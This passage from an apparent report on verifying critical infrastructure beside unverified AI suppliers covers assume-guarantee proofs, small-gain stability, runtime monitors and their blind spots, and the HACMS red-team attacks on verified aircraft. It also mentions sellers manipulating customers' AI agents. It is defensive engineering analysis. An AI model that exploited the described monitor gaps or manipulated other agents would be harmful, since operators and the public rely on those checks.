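Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) explains that the assumption is unavoidable because no component works as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. An electronic circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on every input wire may produce nonsense if one wire carries a voltage halfway between. Their specifications therefore require only that the guarantee not fail until after the assumption has failed. As Abadi and Plotkin write in *A Logical View of Composition*, "the system's obligations are void when the environment operates incorrectly".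 When the pump controller's sensor freezes, the proof is still mathematically correct, but nobody can conclude anything from it about the level in the tank.

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026, supported by ARIA) gives two conditions for a component that changes step by step. From any safe state, every input that satisfies the assumption must lead to a safe state. Every safe state must also produce an output that satisfies the guarantee. The pump proof has this form. The safe states are tank levels between 3,000 and 9,200 cubic metres, and the assumption covers demand, pump speed, sensor error and power.

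In Capucci and Myers's framework, certifying a combined system requires certifying both its components and its wiring, meaning which outputs feed which inputs. The components' guarantees, together with whatever the outside world supplies, must imply every component's assumption and the guarantee for the whole system. Suppose a power company proves that its voltage stays within 10 per cent of normal, while the proof about the pumps assumes it stays within 5 per cent. The wiring check therefore fails, even though both proofs are correct.

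Passing that check takes cooperation between companies. A utility that relies on a supplier's proof needs good reason to believe that the proof describes the system the supplier actually runs, and Ammann's thesis lists establishing this among the programme's open challenges. Some suppliers will also refuse to disclose details, so she mentions methods that let a company demonstrate a proof without revealing sensitive information. A supplier that uses general-purpose AI has no proof to share, so the wiring check depends on an estimate of how that supplier will behave.

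### When circular guarantees hold

If systems depend on one another in a chain, engineers can check them in order. But power and water depend on each other, so the reasoning is circular. Abadi and Lamport use two tiny programs to show when circular reasoning is harmless. Each program controls one number, which starts at 0, and repeatedly copies the other program's number into its own.

Suppose two programs each hold a number that starts at 0, and each repeatedly copies the other's number. If each guarantees that its number will always be 0 provided the other's is, then both numbers will always be 0, without any further assumption. The first program to change its number would break its guarantee, because the other's number would still be 0. Now suppose each program guarantees that its number will eventually become 1 provided the other's does. Each meets its guarantee, because it would copy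 the other's 1. But when they run together, both numbers stay at 0 forever.

"Always 0" can only fail at a particular moment, so one of the programs has to fail first. Logicians call this kind of requirement a safety property. "Eventually 1" isn't one, because it can fail without failing at any particular moment.

Infrastructure needs guarantees that it will keep running and that it will restart after a failure. A power station might guarantee to keep running while it receives cooling water, and a water plant to keep pumping while it has electricity. If both are running and neither fails on its own, these guarantees ensure that both keep running. But if a storm stops both, and each operator guarantees only to restart once the other has, both guarantees could be true while the city remains without power. Restarting then requires something that depends on neither plant, such as a generator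 that needs no cooling water from the mains.

Even for safety properties, the circular argument is valid only under conditions that infrastructure may not meet. Each system must keep its guarantee until after its assumption has failed, so physical equipment needs some reserve, even if only a battery. Abadi and Plotkin add that the guarantees must concern separate processes. Otherwise the argument shows only that a claim implies itself. If one cloud service can change the settings of both the power station and the water plant, the two are no longer separate in the way the argument requires.

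Physical systems also affect each other to varying degrees. *Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) treats the influence of neighbouring systems as a disturbance that each system must withstand. Changing one system's guarantee changes what the others must assume, so engineers cannot settle the guarantees one at a time. The method searches for a compatible set of guarantees, scoring each candidate set by how far it is from being compatible. It also requires every subsystem's contract (its assumptions and guarantees) to be available to all the others, and an unverified neighbour may have no contract.

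### Feedback loops and the small-gain condition

Systems that react to each other can also amplify each other's disturbances. According to *A Small-Gain Theorem for a Wide Class of Feedback Systems with Control Applications*, connecting two systems in a feedback loop can create a system that behaves in a fundamentally different way from either part.

Suppose a group of pump controllers responds to the price of electricity, and an AI trader sets that price in response to demand. If a 1 per cent change in price moves demand by at most 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent change in demand moves the price by at most 0.5 per cent, the two systems have gains of 0.8 and 0.5. A disturbance that travels once round the loop then comes back at most 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 times as large. Each further round shrinks it again, so the original disturbance and all its returns add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67,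 times the original. With gains of 1.25 and 0.9, the product is 1.125, and each round can be larger than the last.

The small-gain condition requires the product of the gains round the loop to stay below 1. *On an Abstraction of Lyapunov and Lagrange Stability* (2025) proves, in a very general form, that such a condition guarantees stability. A loop that fails it may still be stable, but its stability would have to be shown another way.

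The small-gain condition is useful when a verified system has an unverified neighbour, because the operator needs to know only the neighbour's gain. If the pump controllers have a proven gain of 0.1, the loop is stable as long as the trader's gain is below 10. However, the relevant gain is the combined gain of all the controllers reacting to the same price. One utility hardly moves the market, but if hundreds buy the same verified controller, their reactions add up, which a proof about a single controller would not reveal.

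Capucci and Myers build a similar test into their method for combining certified systems. The method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity rather like the energy of a swinging pendulum, which engineers show will keep falling until the system settles. Connecting systems can use up part of the rate at which it falls. Capucci and Myers call that part the slack, and the slacks add up with each connection. In the simplest case, each slack is a fixed fraction, and the fractions must total less than 1. If each connection uses 0.2, four connections leave a margin of 0.2, which a fifth would use up. The paper supplies the algebra and leaves practical implementations to future work.

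### The objection that safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents involving software, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations that run it. Reliable parts are not enough, because accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification. In the case of the frozen sensor, for example, the controller follows its rule until the town runs out of water.

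In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small failures in a system with complex interactions can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, with little slack or time between one step and the next, the failures spread before anyone can understand them. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can add complexity and so create new ways to fail.

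Mainstream safety engineering accepts much of this. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, treats determining whether a combination of components will be safe overall as a major part of verification. It also states that the success of a safety case, the file of evidence that a system is safe, depends on the system operating in an environment similar to the one its designers considered.

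Assume-guarantee reasoning does account for the whole, because the wiring check applies to the whole. Its weak point is a connection that nobody put in the diagram. When the burst pipe in Rome flooded a telecoms site in 2004, the two were linked by location. A diagram of which system supplies which might well have left that link out.

An unverified neighbour may also be hard to describe. The National Academies distinguish closed worlds, which engineers have fully mapped and modelled, from open worlds, where new things turn up. A supplier that uses general-purpose AI makes a pump house's surroundings more like an open world. The supplier may replace its model overnight, or an agent may rewrite the software behind a data link, without changing the format of the data. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can write a useful description of such a neighbour. A narrow description may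 be false, and one broad enough to be true may be too weak to support a useful proof.

### Worst-case assumptions and monitors

The framework's defenders reply that a world model can be vague and still be true. Dalrymple and colleagues want a model that, where feasible, includes too many possibilities rather than too few, and they do not require it to be complete.

Let e be the largest sensor error that the world model allows, in cubic metres. The heaviest demand can take 800 from the tank in an hour, and the level must not fall below 3,000, so the pumps must run at full power whenever the reading is below 3,800 + e. Full pumping can add 1,000 in an hour to a tank that holds 10,000, so the pumps must stop whenever the reading is above 9,000 − e. Between those readings, the AI can choose any pumping rate. This range is 5,200 − 2e wide, which is 4,800 when e is 200 and 1,200 when e is 2,000.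 If e exceeds 2,600, the two requirements contradict each other, and no rule based only on the latest reading can keep the tank within its limits.

A sensor frozen at 6,000 is wrong by 3,000 by the time the level reaches the fire reserve. The assumption that the sensor might send any reading is certainly true, but the proof fails under it. The utility could then weaken the specification to let the tank overflow. Running the pumps continuously at full capacity would keep the town supplied but might waste up to 1,000 cubic metres an hour. A better answer is to wire simple float switches in the tank directly to the pumps to enforce the upper and lower limits. The AI could still use the supplier's data to decide when to buy electricity, but the safety of the tank would no longer depend on that data.

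Worst-case assumptions can protect against bad input, provided the operator has a local substitute for whatever the neighbour supplies. In the formula, the float switches lower q for the data link. They are a form of isolation and make the proof worth more.

Runtime monitors compare incoming data with the world model and are meant to catch cases that the assumptions miss. Ammann describes them as an extra layer of defence. Critics rightly point out that a monitor would be unnecessary if the guarantee covered everything, but this does little to weaken the defenders' case, since they say openly that a guarantee is relative to a model. A more serious problem is that a loose model allows a wider range of data, so the monitor flags less.

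If the sensor freezes at 6,000 while the pumps are off, the monitor would not raise the alarm, because the world model allows for a town that is using no water. Meanwhile, heavy demand could drain the tank to its fire reserve in three and a half hours. If the pumps were running at full power, the true level would have to rise by at least 200 an hour. Allowing for an error of 200 in each reading, the monitor could establish that something was wrong only in the third hour. Assuming a higher minimum demand would let the monitor detect a fault sooner, but the assumption would be more likely to be false.

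Monitors that use machine learning to recognise unusual data are also limited because, according to the National Academies, existing methods struggle to tell whether a new input resembles the data they learned from.

Neighbours also change over time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators could deploy an AI system for a fixed period, after which it would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it had passed verification again. That would limit how long a utility relied on an outdated description of its suppliers, but someone would have to notice what had changed before renewing the proof.

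### When the safest fallback is to stop

The defenders' last protection is the verified backup controller. Ammann's thesis proposes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup together, as one system. The backup's verification also assumes that its environment provides working pumps, electricity and at least one reliable reading.

For many machines, the backup can simply be to stop. A train is usually safe once it is standing still. If a laboratory halts its DNA synthesis machine because something looks wrong, it loses some work. But if a water utility stops, its customers lose their water, which is the harm they fear most.

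Suppose the power fails when the tank holds 9,200 cubic metres. At the heaviest demand, it drains to 3,000 cubic metres in seven and three-quarter hours. If the controller can close the valve to the town, it can still meet its specification by cutting everyone off and saving the rest for the fire brigade, so the proof would hold even while the taps were dry. A specification that also required the taps to run would better reflect what people want, but no controller could meet it indefinitely without electricity.

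The sample requirement in the first *Safeguarded AI* thesis limits the harm a controller does to people who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If "nothing" means leaving the pumps off, a controller that stops pumping can never break that rule. The specification for a water or power utility should instead compare the outcome with ordinary service.

The formula assumed that a verified node no longer sends failures outward, but if the node responds to bad input by shutting down safely, its customers still lose service. If an unverified pump controller failed in 2 per cent of years, and its verified replacement shut down for safety in 3 per cent, the power station that needs the water would lose its supply more often than before. Engineers can reduce this problem by designing fallbacks that keep a basic service going, such as pumping at a fixed rate under the control of the float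 switches. This pumping still needs electricity, however, and if two neighbours each stop until the other is running normally, neither will restart, like the two programs that wait for ever.

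## Experiments on verified and unverified systems working side by side

Float switches protect the town's tank by keeping a supplier's data out of the most important decisions. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested a similar separation on real aircraft in the 2010s. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), engineers ran verified software alongside unverified software in a small drone and in Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA also hired a red team of professional hackers to try to break in. HACMS is the closest thing to a direct experiment on what verification protects when attackers control neighbouring software.

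### What the attackers had and how far they got

The rules mostly favoured the attackers. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who managed the programme, report in *The HACMS program* that the red team had six weeks for each attempt, with all the source code and design documents. Until the last phase, attacks that needed physical access did not count, and everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), who built much of the software, give more details in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*.

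| Stage | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work began | Documents and source code | Serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The team could seize the drone in flight and broke into the helicopter within an hour |
| Phase 1 (drone) | The same, attacking by radio | No break-in |
| Phase 2 (drone and helicopter) | The same, plus administrator rights over one partition, a walled-off section of the mission computer | Destroyed the camera software there, but could not leave the partition or disturb the flight |
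| Phase 3 (helicopter in flight) | An infected USB device, and malicious software in the camera system | Compromised some subsystems, but could not affect safe flight |

The second phase is the most relevant to the niche. The mission computer, which communicates with the ground station, ran seL4, the verified operating-system core that Ammann cites as her precedent. One partition held the security-critical code, and the other held unverified Linux and an unverified camera program. The engineers handed over administrator rights on the Linux partition to simulate a supplier whose software an enemy already controlled.

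seL4 contains such an intruder through permissions. A program can use a piece of memory, or send a message to another program, only if it holds a token for that particular thing, called a capability. The kernel's designers proved that no program can ever gain more rights than the system's written policy allows, and that no program can change data the policy puts out of its reach. Administrator rights inside Linux are therefore worth nothing outside it. On the helicopter, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the worst a captured camera system could do was send false data to the program managing the mission.

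In February 2017 the team repeated the attack on the helicopter while it was flying. DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study of the programme, reports that the two test pilots on board noticed no difference in how it flew. DARPA took the drone to the DEF CON hacking convention in August 2021, where visitors' attacks also failed, according to Gernot Heiser (2021) of the seL4 team.

All these accounts come from people who ran the programme or built the software. The red team was a little more reserved in its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote. It called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and found no breach of isolation in the verified components. The red team also worked without the tools attackers have now. The cybersecurity call that Dalrymple's former programme issued in May 2026 cites an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the most security-hardened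 operating systems. Attackers with better tools cannot break a correct proof, but they will search harder for flaws in its assumptions and in the unverified parts.

### How much of the aircraft was verified

DARPA reports that about 80,000 of the drone's 100,000 lines of code were rewritten with formal methods. Cofer and colleagues report that by the end of the project, the new software made up all of the drone's code and most of the helicopter's.

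However, "verified" meant different things for different parts of the software. seL4 had a proof that its code does what its specification describes. The engineers wrote much of the flight and communication software in Ivory, a language that rules out the memory errors hackers often exploit, but an Ivory program can still do the wrong thing. The helicopter's network software was ordinary C. The engineers accepted this because the aircraft encrypted its messages, so an intruder in the network software could disrupt traffic but not forge a command.

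The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system. The team accepted this because the flight computer could reach the outside world only through the mission computer, which ran seL4. No theorem covered the whole aircraft, and the argument connecting the proofs to its overall security remained informal.

This is encouraging for the niche proposal. Engineers protected a large amount of unverified code by proving properties of a small kernel and controlling every route in. They did this on an existing aircraft, and Boeing's own engineers did most of the work. They first ran the helicopter's old mission software unchanged on seL4, which did not by itself improve safety. Then they split the software into partitions with narrow channels between them and rewrote the critical partitions, leaving the camera and Wi-Fi in Linux.

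Each of those steps required authority over the whole machine. Boeing could decide that the camera would communicate only with the mission manager. A water utility can impose such limits on its own control room, but not on the power company or the firm that runs the data link. The method is also less effective if the architecture changes while the system is running, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. A supplier's AI agent would make such a change if it set up a new connection overnight.

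### Which routes the flights tested

HACMS tested two forms of bad input. The kernel's proof covered hostile code in the camera partition, but only the mission manager's validation check guarded against false data sent through the permitted channel. The reported attacks tried to disable the aircraft's equipment or send the aircraft into forbidden airspace. A camera that kept sending plausible pictures of the wrong hillside would be harder to catch, and would resemble the water utility's sensor frozen at 6,000.

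The programme did not try to limit what a trusted party could order. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that crashes the aircraft, and saw no straightforward defence if an attacker took over that user's identity. Military drones need to allow this, but the assumption is awkward for infrastructure, where operators routinely act on their neighbours' instructions. For instance, a grid operator may order a large customer to cut its demand, and the order would pass every check on who sent it even if a faulty AI had composed it.

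The experiments hardly tested loss of service. The team excluded jamming, since nobody can stop others from transmitting on the same frequencies, and gave the aircraft a rule for what to do when it lost the radio link. They proved that the drone's motor controller would eventually act on every properly authenticated message that reached the drone. The aircraft did not need the camera program that the red team destroyed. An aircraft also carries its own fuel, so it is self-sufficient during a flight.

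The test also left out failures with a shared cause. The partitions ran on the same processor and kernel, and the programme assumed the processor was correct. seL4's proofs do not cover timing channels, through which one program can infer what another is doing from how long operations take. If thousands of utilities ran the same kernel on the same chip, a flaw in the chip would affect all of them.

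Defending even a single aircraft was still a research problem in 2025 if attackers controlled both the ground station and onboard software. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) point out in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* that earlier defences dealt with one or the other, but not both at once. Their design adds runtime monitoring to seL4's isolation.

HACMS also did not verify anything that learns. Its flight software was conventional code, and the vision program, which looked for objects of a chosen colour, ran on the unverified side. The part of HACMS most like the pump rule was the geofence added in the third phase, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. Like the pump rule, it could in principle also confine a learned controller, if its position readings are correct.

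### What a proof costs now

Until recently, the work of verification was the main reason to keep the verified part of a system small. The seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to the ARIA call. Fisher and colleagues count 22 person-years, with two for design and implementation, eleven for the proof and nine for tools. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, reports about 25 and thinks it could do the job again in under ten. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or roughly 50 lines for every line of code.

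The group compares this with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a traditional high-level security certification, which would cost $8.7 million for seL4 and give less assurance. HACMS also showed that later users need not pay the original cost again. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that once the kernel existed, systems built on it could cost less than traditional testing.

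AI has made new proofs much cheaper. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers used Anthropic's Claude to verify xv6, a small operating system written for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code and runs on several processor cores at once. Fisher and colleagues still listed verifying this kind of program as an open challenge in 2017. The work took 102 days, including developing the underlying framework. The surviving records cover 492 agent sessions, 2,153 hours of agent running time and 6,058 prompts, or about 60 a day. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also rented some cloud computers.

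Even if both researchers worked full time, that is less than one person-year. The fairest comparison is with the ten person-years the seL4 group thinks it would need to repeat its work, since its original figure includes inventing tools that others can now use. The xv6 team needed about a tenth of those ten person-years for a kernel seven-tenths the size. This ratio is rough because the two proofs establish different things.

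Other recent work supports this. According to Lean (2026), a talk about the proof language of that name, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify a safety checker for the smart-contract language Move in 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, while Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an off-the-shelf coding agent given whole theorems got better results than specialised proof systems had.

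Progress is uneven across proof languages. The ARIA call cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models had to write both a program and its proof for each of 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, which automates much of the proving, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. These were off-the-shelf 2025 models, so the figures are now a lower bound on what language models can do.

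If cheaper proofs cut the cost of verified AI from a hundred times that of ordinary AI per action to ten times, the extra cost of bringing four suppliers inside the boundary would fall from 50 per cent to about 4.5. An operator could then afford to verify its neighbours' software as well as its own, if they agreed.

However, these results concern conventional programs, with AI doing the proving. They do not show that a learned controller behaves safely or make the environment assumption more likely to hold. While verifying xv6, the researchers found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the formal processor model that the proof relied on. Fisher and colleagues recount that researchers had earlier spent six processor-years testing compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, on random programs. They found no errors in the verified core of one compiler, CompCert, but did find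 some in its unverified front end and its hardware model.

### ARIA's attempt to repeat the test

ARIA (2025) cited HACMS as the precedent for its turn towards cybersecurity, and recruited Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, as its chief executive. Through a £20 million call, ARIA planned to fund three to six teams that would use AI to build and verify security software, and one independent red team that would attack all of it. Work was to begin on 1 September 2026 in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one of attack and one of review.

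On that timetable, the first attacks would have taken place in mid-October. By early December, ARIA had published no red-team results, and the web page of Dalrymple's former programme still said the chosen teams would be announced "in the coming months".

When results come, they will cover less ground than the helicopter flights in one respect, because the call is limited to "pure cyber", meaning attacks carried out by sending data to running code. By the call's estimate, such attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. Supply-chain compromise, misconfiguration, the deception of staff and physical side channels are left to other defences, whereas HACMS included malicious camera software to represent a supply-chain attack. The red team will have only a week for each attack, compared with six in HACMS, although it can watch the builders throughout and is expected to use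 AI itself.

The preferred targets in the call include network boundaries, remote access and software updates in critical infrastructure. A verified gateway of that kind guards against input that breaks the rules of a connection, but it cannot help when the neighbour sends well-formed data that is wrong.

### Agents on the other side of the boundary

Many of those neighbours will be AI agents, which plan, act and respond to the results in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may control them all, several may share agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. HACMS resembled the first case. A utility and its suppliers fit the second at best. The report warns that in such deployments, failures can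 arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls reach.

Reid and colleagues also explain why success at writing proofs is a poor predictor of how agents will behave elsewhere. Agents do best where a computer can check their output quickly, as in programming. They struggle in long-range planning, where nothing shows whether a plan was the best one and early mistakes compound. Proofs are an extreme example of checkable work, while buying electricity for next week is much closer to long-range planning.

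*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares a single language-model agent with four ways of organising a group, using 180 configurations and tasks such as financial analysis and web research. When agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, errors were amplified 17.2 times relative to the single agent. With a central coordinator, they were amplified 4.4 times. This is a test of bad input, since one agent's mistake enters the group's result while everything appears to be working. But the experimenters owned every agent and could appoint the coordinator. Independent companies would have to agree on one, and the study shows how much worse errors could become if they didn't.

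Buying from a different AI company than one's neighbours would not be enough either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models, using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

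This evidence about a shared cause weakens a common safeguard, which is to act only when two models agree. If two models each misread the state of a pump 5 per cent of the time, and give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of the cases where both are wrong, a wrong answer passes the check in 0.15 per cent of all cases when their errors are independent and 3 per cent when they always err together. An operator cannot tell from the 60 per cent figure alone where in that range a pair of models lies, because it covers only the cases in which both were wrong. Exam questions and job applications also differ greatly from pump readings, so the utility would need to measure the overlap in errors on its own data.

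*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which language-model agents acted for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The best models came close to the ideal outcome, but only when the search system found them the right sellers, and performance fell sharply as the number of options grew. All the models favoured the first offer they received, which made answering quickly worth 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality.

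A bias that every model has is a shared cause of failure, even if no component has broken. If buyers in an electricity market had the same bias, many utilities might rush to the same fast-responding supplier, and all would suffer if that supplier failed. The Microsoft team also tested bad input by letting some sellers try to manipulate the customers' agents. How well the agents resisted depended heavily on the model behind them, so a utility cannot use one failure rate for every neighbour that uses AI. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be less biased and harder to manipulate.

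Research on power grids has focused more on building controllers than on testing how they fail. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* project aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries using agents that learn by trial and error. According to the project's description, grid operators will not adopt this kind of learning because it lacks safety guarantees. The project's first published method accounts for local network limits and uncertainty, but a simulation of cooperating devices does not show what happens when one of them sends false readings or loses its data link.

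The same group has shown that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by letting a learned controller limit the power their chips draw from moment to moment. The grid and the data centres would then depend on each other, which might create a new way for service to be lost. A data centre that cuts its power during a grid disturbance could slow the AI services that other operators are using to manage that disturbance.

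## What outage records show about failures crossing sectors

Experiments show which failures can spread between neighbouring systems, but not how often they do in an ordinary year. Measuring that requires collecting data on real outages and working out where each one began. Operators treat such details as sensitive, and van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011), in *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, called the evidence extremely scarce and turned to news reports.

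### A database built from the news

Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied science, and Delft University of Technology used a database of serious disruptions to critical infrastructure worldwide, which staff updated daily from news reports. It held over 2,375 incidents when Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues first searched it for cascades in *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (2009). Their follow-up, *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (2010), used data up to June 2009, when the database held over 4,500 incidents. Both papers cover patterns in Europe, and *Review on modeling and simulation of interdependent critical infrastructure systems* (Ouyang, 2014) gives the European sample as 1,749 incidents in 29 countries.

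Van Eeten and colleagues found that failures cross from one sector to another fairly often, contrary to expert opinion at the time. However, the failures followed a small number of one-way pathways around energy and telecoms, and most cascades stopped quickly. Stergiopoulos and colleagues, summarising statistics of this kind, add that failures rarely reach a node four or five steps down a chain.

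Failures that ran in both directions between sectors were even rarer. According to Ouyang, the 1,749 European incidents included only two cases of interdependency, or fewer than one in 800. Even allowing for chance, the true rate among incidents that reach the press is unlikely to be above about one in 240.

Many experts wanted governments to regulate infrastructure more tightly because cascades seemed unpredictable and potentially catastrophic. Van Eeten and colleagues argued that the case for intrusive oversight is weaker if most cascades follow a few known routes and soon stop. This argument applies to the niche proposal, which is a strict form of oversight because it would restrict which AI an operator may use. But the finding also makes a narrow set of rules more plausible, because it suggests where to apply them.

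Ouyang offers three possible explanations for why the cascades stopped and does not choose between them. If dependencies are weak, a boundary around critical systems should be fairly easy to maintain. If operators manage their dependencies well, the chains are short because of spare generators and experienced staff, and might grow longer if a company replaced the staff with AI agents. If some dependencies work at a technical level that journalists never hear about, the database cannot show how long the chains are.

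### What fails after the lights go out

A second group of researchers started from large power failures and recorded what else stopped working. McDaniels and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Framework for Characterizing Infrastructure Failure Interdependencies*, used media reports and official assessments written afterwards to study the 2003 North American blackout and the outages caused by the 1998 Quebec ice storm and three hurricanes that struck Florida in 2004.

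Each knock-on failure received two scores. The impact score multiplies how long the failure lasted by a weight for its severity, and the extent score multiplies the area affected by the number of people affected. A mild problem can therefore have as high an impact score as a grave one if it lasts long enough. For example, 30 hours without air conditioning at severity 1 scores the same as 10 hours without water at severity 3. Failures that score high on both measures are the first candidates for prevention.

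In all five events, the most significant knock-on failures included heating, ventilation and air conditioning in buildings, water systems, health services and road transport. Water systems are usually part of the niche. But McDaniels and colleagues selected events in which the power had failed, so their results cannot show how often cascades begin in other sectors. The Dutch sample, which included disruptions from every sector, is better evidence for that.

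Hurricanes also make it hard to tell what caused a failure. A road may close because its traffic signals have no electricity, which is a cascade. It may also close because a tree has fallen on it, which isn't a cascade because the storm caused both the fallen tree and the power failure.

The sectors hit hardest can change as repairs proceed. Ouyang describes a database of incident reports from the three months after the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001. Power and transport had many incidents linked to dependencies, but only in the first week. Banking, government and emergency services were increasingly affected as restoration went on, partly because they depended on other sectors. A payment system could therefore have its worst problems after the power company has declared the emergency over.

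Mendonça and Wallace, whose work Ouyang also reviews, measured how closely disruptions in different infrastructures moved together after the same attack, and found statistically significant correlations for half of all the pairs. This seems to contradict the Dutch picture of a few routes, but a correlation does not show that one system needs the other. Two networks under the same collapsed buildings will fail and recover on similar schedules even if no cable joins them. The Dutch team looked for failures that caused other failures, which are harder to identify from newspaper reports but closer to what someone drawing a boundary needs to know.

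### Why the network models give a different picture

In the best-known network model, each power station depends on a communications node that depends on the same station. In the Dutch outage records, dependence looks much more one-sided. Energy and telecoms supply all the other sectors, but failures in those sectors do them little damage.

After heavy damage, it matters a great deal whether the dependence is mutual or one-way. If 40 per cent of the power stations fail in the coupled networks with four links per node, and each network needs the other, both collapse completely. If the communications nodes need electricity but the stations can run without communications, the grid settles with 53 per cent of its stations working and the communications network with 43 per cent of its nodes. The full collapse begins with the same two steps, but here the cascade stops because communications failures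 do not affect the grid. With one-way dependence, the communications network shrinks smoothly as more stations fail, and it keeps a working cluster until about 60 per cent of them have failed, compared with 39 per cent under mutual dependence.

After light damage, the result is almost the same whether or not the grid depends on the communications network in return. If only 5 per cent of the stations fail, about 90 per cent of the communications nodes still work at the end either way. Most outages in a news database are small compared with a whole national network, so one would expect short cascades with or without that dependence, and they are weak evidence against the models. The two recorded cases of interdependency are stronger evidence because they are based on reported causes rather than the length of the chain.

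Some loops, though, would be easy to overlook. Ouyang reviewed six disasters, including the 2003 blackout, the British floods of 2007 and the Chilean earthquake of 2010, for evidence that infrastructures depend on each other. Loss of electricity interrupted mobile phone services, which then hampered the coordination of repairs to the power system. Engineers call this an escalating failure, in which one disruption makes another worse or slows its repair. A search of news reports for power failures that led to a second power failure would miss this loop, because the power was already off and the effect was to prolong the outage.

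When everything is running, dependence between sectors goes mostly one way, so engineers can check proofs in order, starting with power. During a restart after a large blackout, the sectors depend on each other, so the reasoning behind the guarantees becomes circular.

### What journalists miss

Suppose journalists identify each link in a chain of failures with probability r. A chain of four links then appears in full with probability r⁴, or one in sixteen if r is a half, so chains would look short in the database even if many were long. A loop from power to telecoms and back has two links, so two recorded loops would imply about eight real ones if r is a half. If r is one in ten, they would imply about 200, which is more than a tenth of the European sample. Loops would be common only if journalists missed a large share of the links, but we cannot rule that out from the database alone.

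Another bias pushes the opposite way. A failure that spreads from a substation to a hospital and a railway makes a better story than one that stays in the substation. Cascades are therefore likely to be over-represented among reported incidents, while the technical links inside each cascade go under-reported. As a result, the records may exaggerate both how common cascades are and how short they are.

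Researchers, too, give minor failures little attention. *Resilience in interorganizational networks* (2021) used archives on 277 everyday disruptions because most earlier research had dealt with large disasters. *Identification of Sources of Failures and Their Propagation in Critical Infrastructures* (2006) used 12 years of published failure reports to study how communications and computing failures spread. Ouyang warns that such databases lack a common method for collecting and defining incidents, so comparing them is risky. Predictions from past records also work well only for events that resemble those already recorded.

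That last weakness is most serious for the worst events. Blackouts affecting at least a million people occur in the United States about every four months on average, according to figures Ouyang cites, and each affects people's lives more than hundreds of local faults do. As an illustration, suppose that the chance of an outage exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to that size raised to the power 1.2, a pattern with a long tail of very large events. The largest 1 per cent of outages, or 17 or 18 events in a sample of 1,749, would then cause about 46 per cent of all losses. The typical cascade could therefore be short and harmless even if a few that behaved differently caused nearly half the harm.

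News reports also mostly cover services that stop, so the records capture loss of service much better than bad input. A water plant that loses electricity makes the news, but one that keeps pumping for a week on slightly wrong sensor readings may not. The records may also misclassify shared causes. If one software fault causes two utilities to fail on the same morning, a reporter may treat the failures as separate incidents or assume that the first caused the second.

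### Records from the age of cloud computing

The data in the 2010 follow-up paper end in June 2009, when far fewer operators had moved their software to distant data centres. A later TNO guide to protecting critical information systems still illustrates cascading failures with European data from 2005 to 2009.

Klaver and Luiijf, two members of the original team, have since explained why the map may have changed. Their *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures* points out that important digital services are hidden inside other sectors or missing from the official list. Electricity networks, for example, depend on precise time signals. Cloud companies may operate from another country and fit poorly into government supervision of infrastructure. Many sectors also buy the same software, which gives them a shared cause of failure. However, Klaver and Luiijf define a common-cause failure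 as one that hits several infrastructures in the same area at about the same time. A flood fits that definition, but a software fault may not, because the affected customers may share only a supplier.

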